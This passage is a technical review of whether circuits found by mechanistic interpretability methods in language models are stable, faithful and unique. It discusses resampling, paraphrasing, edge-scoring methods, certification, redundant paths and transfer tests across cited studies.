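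They conclude that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to changes in the prompts, but fresh datasets contain sampling noise too. A bootstrap dataset leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, yet its average varies about as much as the average of a fresh dataset of the same size. Circuits from fresh datasets should therefore differ at least as much as circuits from bootstrap datasets. Something other than sampling noise must explain why they differ less, and the results for each model and task give some evidence of what it is.

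| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
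| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The average for paraphrases leaves out subject–verb agreement, because those sentences were too simple to paraphrase. This omission doesn't explain the gap, because the bootstrap looks even worse over the five rows with all three figures, where the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

The bootstrap circuits were also less faithful. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, they gave a different answer from the full model in 66% of cases, compared with 15% for circuits from fresh datasets. Redrawing prompts from the same dataset shouldn't reduce faithfulness this much, which suggests that the original dataset differed from the fresh ones. If it was smaller, for example, its averages would have been noisier. Lower faithfulness can't fully explain the difference in overlap, because on Greater-Than in the same model, the bootstrap and fresh-dataset circuits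 had similar error rates (21% and 24%) but different overlaps (0.42 and 0.74).

Many of the circuits were also tiny. In a comparison of different settings, IOI circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 12 edges, in a model with nearly 400,000. Two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of only 0.56. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, nearly every setting gave a circuit with a single edge, which makes the perfect overlap in the last row much less impressive. These figures show that very small circuits can be unstable, but they are weak evidence about circuits with hundreds of edges.

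Changing the method could change the circuit more than changing the data did. On Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits with an overlap of 0.09. One took the median of the scores and patched in corrupted activations, while the other summed the scores and patched in average activations. Their error rates were similar, at 20% and 19%. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers test other settings and report each circuit's average overlap under bootstrap resampling.

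### A steadier estimate

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studies three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes with a new sample from the same distribution. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the wording changes. Sample-wise variance is how much faithfulness differs from one input to the next.

They reduce resampling variance with a new way of scoring edges, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). EAP-IG gives the gradient at each step from the corrupted to the clean input equal weight, even if the activation hardly moved during that step. CEAP instead multiplies each gradient by the change in activation over the same step:

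$$s_{\text{CEAP}}(e; x) = \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \big(z_u^{k+1} - z_u^{k}\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_v M(x^{k})$$

Here $x^k$ is the $k$-th point on the path and $z_u^k$ is the activation there. The example below, adapted from their proof, has two edges whose effects add up, and its path goes from the corrupted to the clean input in three steps.

| Edge | Change in activation at each step | Gradient at each step | EAP-IG | CEAP | Real patching |
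|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Edge 1 changes most during the second step, when the output doesn't respond to it. EAP-IG doesn't account for this and ranks edge 1 above edge 2, while CEAP and real patching put edge 2 first. (The EAP-IG scores in the proof are three times as large, which doesn't affect the order.) Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges in the same order as patching when the edges' effects add up like this, but the proof doesn't cover edges that interact.

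The stability test compared circuits found on four samples of 1,000 examples, drawn from datasets of about 10,000. It covered subject–verb agreement, IOI and Greater-Than in four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, and treated each sentence template separately. CEAP circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, but they were not consistently more faithful, so the improvement in stability doesn't by itself show that CEAP finds better edges.

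### Circuits for different wordings

Variance from rephrasing was much harder to reduce. Wu and colleagues built 1,000 sentences about subject–verb agreement from a range of templates and used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each sentence. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also depended on the template for the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

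People can phrase a task in countless ways, so Wu and colleagues argue that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it impossible. However, their results suggest that a handful of circuits may be enough for an unlimited number of wordings, since dozens of templates fall into two groups.

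Some templates also differ in which noun the next verb must agree with. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", it is "senators", near the start. In "The teachers the parent", it is the last word. The circuits for these two sentences had an overlap of 0.13. When Wu and colleagues tested the first sentence's circuit on the second sentence, it favoured the wrong verb form. The second sentence's circuit worked fairly well on the first, preserving a probability difference of 0.26 out of 0.35.

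Méloux and colleagues' overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases is between circuits averaged over whole datasets, so it need not contradict this. If two datasets contain a similar mix of wordings, their averages can be similar even when the circuits for individual sentences differ widely. A stable dataset-level circuit may therefore describe only some of its inputs well.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models trained to have very few non-zero weights would use one circuit for all templates. On a Python task where the model chooses which quotation mark closes a string, the average overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 as the number of non-zero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million. Two ordinary models had higher overlaps, at 0.37 and 0.38. Overlap between different tasks also rose, so the sparser models may have been reusing more of their parts across tasks. Even an overlap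 of 0.31 is well above chance, since these circuits contained about 5% of all edges and two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of about 0.03.

### Inputs with small effects

Faithfulness varied widely between sentences even when each had its own circuit. For one sentence, a circuit with 31 edges had an error equal to 27% of the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs. With more edges, the error rose to about 80 times the gap.

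Dividing by a small gap explains much of this, as it did for the exam questions. Wu and colleagues found a second cause, which they call selective contribution scaling. When the gap is small, the strongest edges contribute a smaller share of it and the contributions are spread more evenly, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out relatively more.

Suppose the strongest edges supply 2.5 of a total effect of 3 on one sentence, and 0.2 of a total effect of 0.5 on another. A circuit made of those edges misses 0.5 on the first sentence and 0.3 on the second. The second error is smaller, but it is 60% of the total effect, compared with 17% for the first. In the measurements, sentences with a small gap likewise tended to have smaller raw errors but worse faithfulness scores.

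Wu and colleagues conclude that sample-wise variance is mostly harmless. This is reasonable if the goal is to describe a task, since sentences with small effects contribute little to the total effect. It is less reassuring for explaining one of those sentences, because a circuit that misses 60% of a small effect still leaves most of that effect unexplained. A complete explanation may also need more edges than one for a sentence with a large effect.

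### Components recur but neurons do not

Li and Subramani measured consistency between inputs on a larger scale. They found 1,000 single-input circuits for each of six tasks in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) as the nodes and once with individual MLP neurons.

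Each circuit contained the top 10% of nodes. The table shows reuse, the share of a circuit that belongs to the task's consensus circuit, at a threshold of 50%.

| Median reuse | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Under EAP-IG, components that appeared in all 1,000 circuits made up 38.5% of each circuit on average. For neurons, reuse was close to zero even at a threshold of 85%.

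The size of the units explains much of the difference. Imagine an MLP block with 10,000 neurons, of which each input uses a random 100. Two inputs would share about one neuron, so their neuron circuits would look almost entirely different, but their component circuits would look identical because both inputs use the block. The models in the study had between 234 and 1,188 components, but at least 229,000 neurons.

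Errors in the scores may lower neuron reuse further. The top 10% contains more than 22,000 neurons, many of which probably have tiny effects, so small errors could change which ones are included. But reuse was also low for smaller circuits, so this can't be the only reason. Real patching on a sample of neurons would help separate estimation errors from true differences between inputs.

The few neurons that did recur were generally important. Li and Subramani zeroed the neurons in each consensus circuit and, for comparison, an equal number of random neurons. Zeroing the consensus neurons generally reduced accuracy much more, even though they made up so little of each single-input circuit. But high reuse did not guarantee importance. On Boolean logic, the same components recurred from input to input, yet removing them did little more harm than removing random ones.

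### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A component could appear in every IOI circuit because the model needs it for everything, so consistency alone doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. To test specificity, Li and Subramani zeroed each task's consensus circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. They define the specificity gap as the drop in a task's accuracy from zeroing its own circuit, minus the average drop from zeroing another task's circuit.

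Removing the components of another task's circuit did about as much harm as removing those of the task's own circuit. The gap was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP. For neurons, the gaps were much larger, at 29.4 and 26.8 points, although on IOI, removing the task's own neuron circuit didn't reduce accuracy at all.

The component circuits overlapped too much to be specific to a task. Circuits found with EAP-IG for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

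MLP blocks account for most of the overlap. In the two Gemma 2 models, they made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG consensus circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a single-input circuit at this setting has 23 nodes. Only 26 of the components are MLP blocks, so any two circuits made up only of MLP blocks would share at least 20 nodes, whatever the tasks are. For this model, high consistency and low specificity therefore both follow largely from using whole blocks as nodes.

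In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads). One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text, which suggests a general function unrelated to any particular task. Replacing activations with their averages gave similar results to setting them to zero, which is a drastic change when applied to a whole MLP block.

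Some components were still specific to one task. Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks and removed only the components found in one task's circuit and not the other's. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task they came from, or more.

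Sparse autoencoder features were barely more consistent than neurons and about as specific. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits had a specificity gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. None of the units tested gave circuits that were both consistent and specific.

### Stability and generalisation

Variation between circuits may also show something about the model itself. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, suggests that a model that has learned a general method for a task should use similar edges on every version of it. Sun divides a task into subtasks and scores every edge on each one. He skips the selection step and compares the full lists of scores, so edges can't swap places around a cutoff. If $c_s$ is the list for subtask $s$, stability is the average rank correlation between two randomly chosen subtasks:

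$$\text{stability} = \mathbb{E}_{s, s'}\big[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\big]$$

If there are several ways to divide the task, Sun takes the lowest result.

Sun first studied addition in Gemma 2 2B, using numbers of one to eight digits, which gave 64 subtasks, one for each pair of lengths. When Sun linked subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed roughly five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the answer. Swapping the lengths sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20%. Within each group, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer.

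Higher stability is desirable only when the subtasks require the same method. Removing the parentheses from an expression such as "not (not True)" doesn't change its value. But Phi-1.5, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, had significantly different edge scores for expressions with and without parentheses, and adding them reduced its accuracy by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the value, so the scores should differ. They did differ, and accuracy varied less.

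Sun also tested two larger models on judging whether statements about sports were plausible. Asking the models to reason step by step raised both accuracy and stability. But Sun divided these questions at random, so the result shows only that the scores varied less between samples, not that the models used one method for different kinds of question.

These experiments show that instability and poor generalisation tend to occur together, but they don't establish the cause. When a model gets most answers in a subtask wrong, its edge scores reflect how it fails, so low accuracy could itself make the scores look different. Rank correlation also counts differences among thousands of unimportant edges as much as differences among the important ones.

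### Guarantees of stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, give a mathematical guarantee for dataset-level circuits. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability $p$.
2. Find a circuit from the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge appears.
4. Include an edge if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of all possible runs, with high statistical confidence. Exclude it if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

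Suppose someone then changes $r$ of the examples. In any run that happens to delete all $r$ of them, the change has no effect. This happens with probability $p^r$, so the share of runs that include an edge can change by at most $1 - p^r$. An edge that starts above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5$, which gives

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

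For IOI, Anani and colleagues used 100 sentences with $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.9$, so $r = 9$. Adding, removing or replacing any nine sentences can lower an edge's share by at most 37 percentage points, from 90% to 53%. The majority vote on that edge therefore stays the same, but if a researcher applied the 90% rule again to the changed dataset, the method might abstain on the edge and drop it from the circuit.

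With so much data deleted, each run uses only about five sentences. For Greater-Than, Anani and colleagues deleted 99% of 100 prompts, which raised $r$ to 50 but left an average of one prompt per run. The certified circuit is then close to a consensus of single-input circuits. About 37% of such runs would have no prompts left, so the result also depends on how the method handles an empty dataset.

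Certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, while the EAP-IG circuit needed 30%. On Greater-Than, the figures were 1% and 4%. These are best cases, because Anani and colleagues tried several values of $p$ and $\tau$ and reported the most successful combination for each test. Like averaging, certification tends to leave out edges that matter on only a few inputs.

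With only one input, a researcher can vary the settings instead of deleting examples from a dataset. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) prunes the results of a single attribution run under several settings and calculates the share of those settings under which each edge survives. The final circuit contains only the edges that survive every time. This protects against an arbitrary choice of threshold, but not against errors in the original attribution scores, which all the versions share.

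*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* provides a guarantee closer to the one needed to explain a single input. It uses neural network verification tools to find circuits that stay faithful under every sufficiently small continuous change to the input, or to the activations that replace the rest of the network. According to Anani and colleagues, the exact calculations limit this approach to small models and simple image datasets, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs.

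## How to tell whether two different circuits do the same computation

When two circuits contain different edges, the network may have reached its answers in two different ways, or the search may have returned two descriptions of one computation. Comparing outputs doesn't settle the question. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a toy network that receives two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $x_2$. One circuit has a single node, which holds $x_2$. Another has two nodes, one holding $x_1$ and the other $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which is 1 when the bits differ. Combining the two nodes gives

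$$x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$$

The circuits share no nodes, neither has a node it can do without, and they agree on every input. But they take different steps.

Researchers can compare circuits by counting shared edges, by running each circuit on the other's inputs, or by swapping internal activations between runs. In the toy network, only swapping activations shows that the two circuits take different steps. Replacing the stored $x_1$ with its opposite makes the two-node circuit give the wrong answer, while the one-node circuit never uses that value.

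### Overlap

Overlap takes the least compute to test, since it needs no further runs of the network. Hanna and colleagues warned in 2024 that measuring overlap can't replace measuring faithfulness. For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, they took the smallest circuit they had found that was at least 85% faithful, then ran it on the other tasks. They did find, though, that the more nodes two circuits shared, the better they generally did on each other's tasks, with a correlation of 0.86.

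At moderate levels, however, overlap predicted little about how well one circuit would do another's task. A circuit that completes phrases like "diamonds, and other" with the right category had a node overlap of 0.58 with one that names the country a capital belongs to. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task (1 means as good as that task's own circuit), but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two variants of Greater-Than had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

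A symmetric measure gives each pair of circuits a single value, so it cannot predict two different results for the same pair. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, although losing the edge from the input to the first MLP block can ruin a circuit, while losing many others changes almost nothing. Hanna and colleagues suggest a measure that weights edges by their scores.

Overlap figures also need baselines. In a network with $E$ edges, two random circuits with $a$ and $b$ edges share about $ab/E$ edges by chance. Li and Subramani found that even circuits for the same task can differ a lot when only the scoring method changes. Low overlap between the circuits for two kinds of input is therefore informative only if circuits found from different samples of the same kind overlap clearly more.

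### Transfer

Let $F_{ij}$ be the faithfulness or accuracy of circuit $i$ on the inputs used to find circuit $j$. If $F_{12}$ and $F_{21}$ are both high, each circuit contains enough of the network to handle both sets of inputs. But transfer compares only outputs, so the network may still use other parts on one of the sets, as the toy example shows.

Large circuits have an advantage here, since their extra edges may include those needed for the other inputs. Hanna and colleagues think this is why the category circuit did well on capitals. Failure in one direction may just mean that the smaller circuit lacks a few edges. Rai and colleagues treat failure in both directions as the strongest evidence that two variants of a task use different mechanisms.

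It helps to compare two averages:

$$\text{own-input advantage} = \frac{F_{11} + F_{22}}{2} - \frac{F_{12} + F_{21}}{2}$$

The average score on own inputs and the average score on the other circuit's inputs each include every circuit and every set of inputs once. If one circuit does better everywhere by a fixed amount, or one set of inputs is easier for both circuits, the difference cancels. Suppose a large circuit scores 0.90 on its own inputs and 0.95 on a small circuit's inputs, while the small circuit scores 0.90 on its own inputs and 0.80 on the large circuit's. The large circuit transfers 15 points better than the small one, but the average score on own inputs is only 2.5 points higher than the average on the other circuit's inputs (0.90 versus 0.875).

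### Swapping activations

Researchers can also compare computations by patching an activation from one input into a run on another. In IOI, for example, they might take the signal that controls which name later heads avoid and move it from an ABBA sentence into a BABA sentence. If the answer changes as predicted, the network uses the same kind of signal in both.

This test can distinguish computations that always give the same output, but its strength depends on where the swap takes place. A swap just before the output moves a finished answer from one run to the other, so it would succeed even if the network had computed the two answers in unrelated ways. To compare how the answers were computed, the researcher has to swap at an intermediate step, which requires a hypothesis about what the network computes there.

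### Circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues applied all three tests to a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and must then produce the target word. All the words in a prompt come from one of four bands, based on how often they occur in the model's training text, except in a control condition that mixes the bands in proportion to word frequency. The copying rule is the same in every condition, and the researchers matched the bands for word length.

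They used ACDC to find a circuit for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They did this for each of three draws of words, which gave 75 circuits. In the corrupted prompts, random words from the same band replaced the five repeated words.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
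|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly but reliably more than circuits from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. Judging by structure alone, a researcher might conclude that the models have specialised circuits for rare and common words. But the circuits worked almost as well on other conditions as on their own, even in the largest model, where they shared the fewest edges. (The smallest model does poorly on the task itself, which explains its low accuracy.)

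The scores behind these averages depend on the direction of transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, while circuits for the common bands scored 72% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Averaging over all pairs largely removes the effect, for the reason given above.

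They then looked at which edges were responsible. They started from a strict core, the edges found in all five conditions, and added the edges specific to one band. If $\Delta_{b \to b'}$ is the resulting gain in accuracy on band $b'$ from the edges of band $b$, transfer efficiency is

$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta_{b \to b'} \text{ over the other conditions } b'}{\Delta_{b \to b}}$$

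The value would be near 0 if the edges helped only their own band, and 1 if they helped every band equally. It ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 points on their own band and 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 3 points.

The gains equal the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuits, so the added edges probably included every circuit edge outside the core, not just those found in a single condition. If so, this test largely repeats the ordinary transfer test. Its result still agrees with that of a looser core, made of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, which recovered at least 99% of that gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges found in only one condition added almost nothing to the looser core, and about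 90% of these single-condition edges appeared in only one of the three draws.

The strict core also contains the parts one would expect for copying. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. The strict core includes every head that the researchers classified as an induction head in Pythia-1B, and seven of the eight in Pythia-410M.

A small own-band advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to replacing activations with corrupted ones, because it disappeared when they used zeros and was no longer statistically significant when they used averages. Neither result is strong evidence for this. With zeros, the added edges improved accuracy by less than half a point in the three largest models, so there was almost nothing to compare. With averages, the advantage in those models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points.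 The circuits may therefore be slightly specialised, but much less than the differences in their structure suggest.

The swapping test copies the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into another prompt. In the four larger models, this changed the output to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. The success rate differed by no more than 0.4 points between prompts from different bands and prompts from the same band.

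However, these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models and the third from last in the other two. The models have mostly computed the answer by then, so this is good evidence that they represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but weak evidence that they compute it in the same way.

The one clear difference in processing was that the models settled on a rare word later (78% to 90% of the way through their layers) than on a common word (61% to 72%). The researchers could not identify the cause, but both the full models and the extracted circuits showed this delay, so it doesn't depend on which edges ACDC selected.

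### Whether the tests can detect a real difference

When a test finds no difference between two circuits, the result is persuasive only if the test would have detected a difference had there been one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt indicates which rule to follow. One rule requires the model to find an earlier occurrence of a query token and copy the token after it. The other requires the model to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

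Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads above the first layer damaged only copying, and disabling the MLP blocks in the same layers damaged only the memorised answers. This showed, before any circuit search, that the two rules relied on different components.

In these six models, the usual procedure found clear differences between the circuits for the two rules. Their average overlap was 0.21, compared with 0.79 between repeated circuits for the same rule and 0.14 expected from circuit size alone. A circuit tested on the other rule's prompts chose correctly between the two rules' answers only 58% of the time. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer efficiency of −0.06.

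This was an easy case, because one rule depended on attention and the other on MLP blocks. The procedure could miss subtler differences. ACDC merged token positions, so if two bands used the same edge at different positions, transfer would look better than it should. The tests also can't detect whether two bands use different features within the same component.

A partial replication on subject–verb agreement used rare or common subjects and a second noun between subject and verb. Transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99 for three bands matched for word length. The looser core again performed about as well as the full circuits. Only Pythia-410M had a statistically significant own-band advantage, of 1.9 points. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and transfer was no longer generally better from rare to common words, which fits the explanation based on circuit size. The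 replication did not include the swapping test.

All of this evidence comes from one family of models, two artificial tasks and variation in word frequency. It shows that different edges alone do not imply different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues do not claim that all structural differences are irrelevant.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

The accuracies above come from edge-level evaluation, in which only the selected edges carry clean activations. Many studies instead use source-level evaluation. If a circuit $C$ contains at least one edge leaving a component, all the edges leaving that component stay clean:

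$$C_{\text{source}} = \{(u, v) \in E : (u, v') \in C \text{ for some } v'\}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges in the network. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, so selecting one of them can add the other 408, which the search didn't select.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that their strict core in Pythia-1.4B had an accuracy of about 12% when evaluated at edge level and 97% at source level. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points. Source-level evaluation can therefore make a very incomplete circuit look faithful.

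Two circuits with different edges become the same circuit at source level if those edges leave the same components. They then get identical scores on every input, so the test can't show whether the edges in one circuit can replace those in the other.

### Redundant paths

Redundancy, which makes single edges hard to score, also allows several circuits to fit the same network. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe a network with two identical paths, P and Q, either of which can produce the answer alone. Suppose the logit difference is 3 when at least one path works and 0 when neither does. If ACDC tests P first, the search goes as follows.

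1. It corrupts P. The logit difference stays at 3 because Q still works, so ACDC removes P permanently.
2. It corrupts Q. The logit difference falls to 0, so ACDC keeps Q.

If ACDC tests Q first, it keeps P instead. Both circuits are perfectly faithful and have no edges in common, even though the network and the input are the same.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gate. In an OR gate, any one incoming edge is enough to produce the effect. In an AND gate, every incoming edge is necessary. In an ADDER gate, each edge contributes part of the effect. The smallest faithful circuit contains every edge from the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge from each OR gate. A network with ten two-edge OR gates would therefore have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally small faithful circuits.

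To find the missing alternatives, they patch in both directions. When either of two paths is enough to produce the answer, corrupting just one in a clean run has no effect, but restoring just one in a corrupted run brings back the answer. Edges that matter only when restored belong to OR gates, edges that matter only when corrupted belong to AND gates, and edges that matter both ways belong to ADDER gates.

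On IOI in GPT-2 small, almost all the edges in each OR gate came from components with the same function, as expected of substitutes. Searching in both directions also made repeated searches more consistent. For circuits with 1,000 edges, it reduced the average number of edges that differed between two runs by about 22 with ACDC, and by about 90 with a method that learns which edges to keep.

Backup heads cause a similar problem. Removing a circuit from the full network helps show whether another complete route exists. If circuits P and Q are independent, removing P leaves the behaviour intact. In the copying experiment, removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero, so they were not 75 independent routes. More likely, they share parts the network needs and differ in edges that can replace one another.

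### How many circuits fit

In a small enough network, researchers can try every circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when its two input bits differ. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 536 per circuit that were consistent with the neurons' activations.

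The 85 circuits don't all represent different mechanisms, because adding a harmless edge to a working circuit produces another working circuit. The interpretations are a more serious problem because they assign different logical steps to the same neurons. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers left out the largest circuits, and no network had only one explanation. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

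Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on what it is for. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful for prediction or control without being unique. But controlling a network may require knowing more than one valid circuit. In the example with paths P and Q, disabling only P would not change the answer, because Q would still produce it.

A language model has too many possible circuits to try them all, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for working circuits that share as few edges as possible. Their method learns which edges to keep and penalizes edges that an earlier circuit used. They tested each circuit with every other edge set to zero.

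Two circuits found for IOI in GPT-2 small had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other datasets, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was more than 90% accurate.

Chen, Jin and colleagues explain why so many circuits fit by proving that different sets of edges can have nearly the same total effect when effects approximately add up. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 edges from 20. If the total effects of these sets all lie between 0 and 10 logits, neighbouring totals are about 0.00005 logits apart on average, so many sets have almost the same total effect.

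They conclude that IOI has no unique circuit and no indispensable core. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker, because all 20 circuits found with the penalty shared 11 edges, while 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly share none. Those 11 edges alone gave an accuracy above 90%. Three of them, which form a single path from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output, gave 86.7%.

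This three-edge circuit may not work the way the full network does. Its attention head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to lower the right name's score in the full network. The circuit includes only the head's value input, so it can't control where the head attends. The head probably attends equally to every token and lowers each name's score according to how often the name appears, which favours the name that appears once.

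Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue that their circuits are not backups, since all of them are active in normal operation. But they tested each circuit with everything else switched off, which is when backups take over. Removing either of the two large circuits from the full network also reduced accuracy to about 46%, although more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. If the other circuit were independent, it should have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the remaining parts of the network interfere with the other circuit.

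### What this means for a single input

With only one input, there are fewer ways to rule circuits out. Let $\mathcal{F}(D)$ be the set of circuits that match the network, within some tolerance, on every input in $D$. If $D'$ is part of $D$, then

$$D' \subseteq D \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{F}(D) \subseteq \mathcal{F}(D')$$

If a circuit has to be faithful on every input tested, adding an input can rule out circuits but never let new ones in. For example, a circuit that always outputs the first name in the sentence fits any ABBA sentence, but a BABA sentence would rule it out. This doesn't apply if the circuit only has to be faithful on average. Low overlap between two single-input circuits is therefore even weaker evidence of different mechanisms than low overlap between two dataset-level circuits.

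An experiment by Chen, Jin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they prohibited the three edges described above and searched for a circuit for all IOI sentences, they found none with an accuracy above 80%. When they searched on ABBA and BABA sentences separately, they found circuits that worked well without those edges and used less than 3.5% of the network.

A stricter test of the output can partly make up for having few inputs. Chen, Jin and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning repeatedly to find circuits for IOI. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.06 when the circuits only had to favour the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every token. A researcher studying one prompt can use the same stricter requirement.

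Circuits that do equally well on average may also differ on the particular input being studied. In the four larger models in the copying experiment, two circuits were both right or both wrong on only 78% to 93% of examples. This agreement was no higher for pairs from the same band than for pairs from different bands.

None of these studies measures how many circuits fit a single prompt in a language model. A direct test would search for dissimilar circuits on one sentence, then ten, then a thousand, with the same circuit size and required accuracy each time. The change in overlap between the circuits would show how much additional inputs narrow the range of circuits that fit.

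## Tasks whose examples use different mechanisms, and grouping examples before averaging

Several different circuits can fit one computation. A circuit can also cover more than one computation, mainly when it is found for a whole dataset, because averaging the edge scores combines whatever the network does on different examples. The resulting circuit can still be faithful.

### One circuit for two tasks

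Rai and colleagues mixed two unrelated tasks in equal parts, ran EAP-IG on the mixture as if it were one task, and kept the top 5% of edges. One mixture, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had 300 sums such as "10 + 50 =" and 300 prompts that test entity binding, the ability to keep track of which things belong together. In a typical entity-binding prompt, some medicine is in box D and a rose is in box C, and the model has to name what box D contains. They tested each circuit on 200 new prompts per task.

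| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both sums and boxes.

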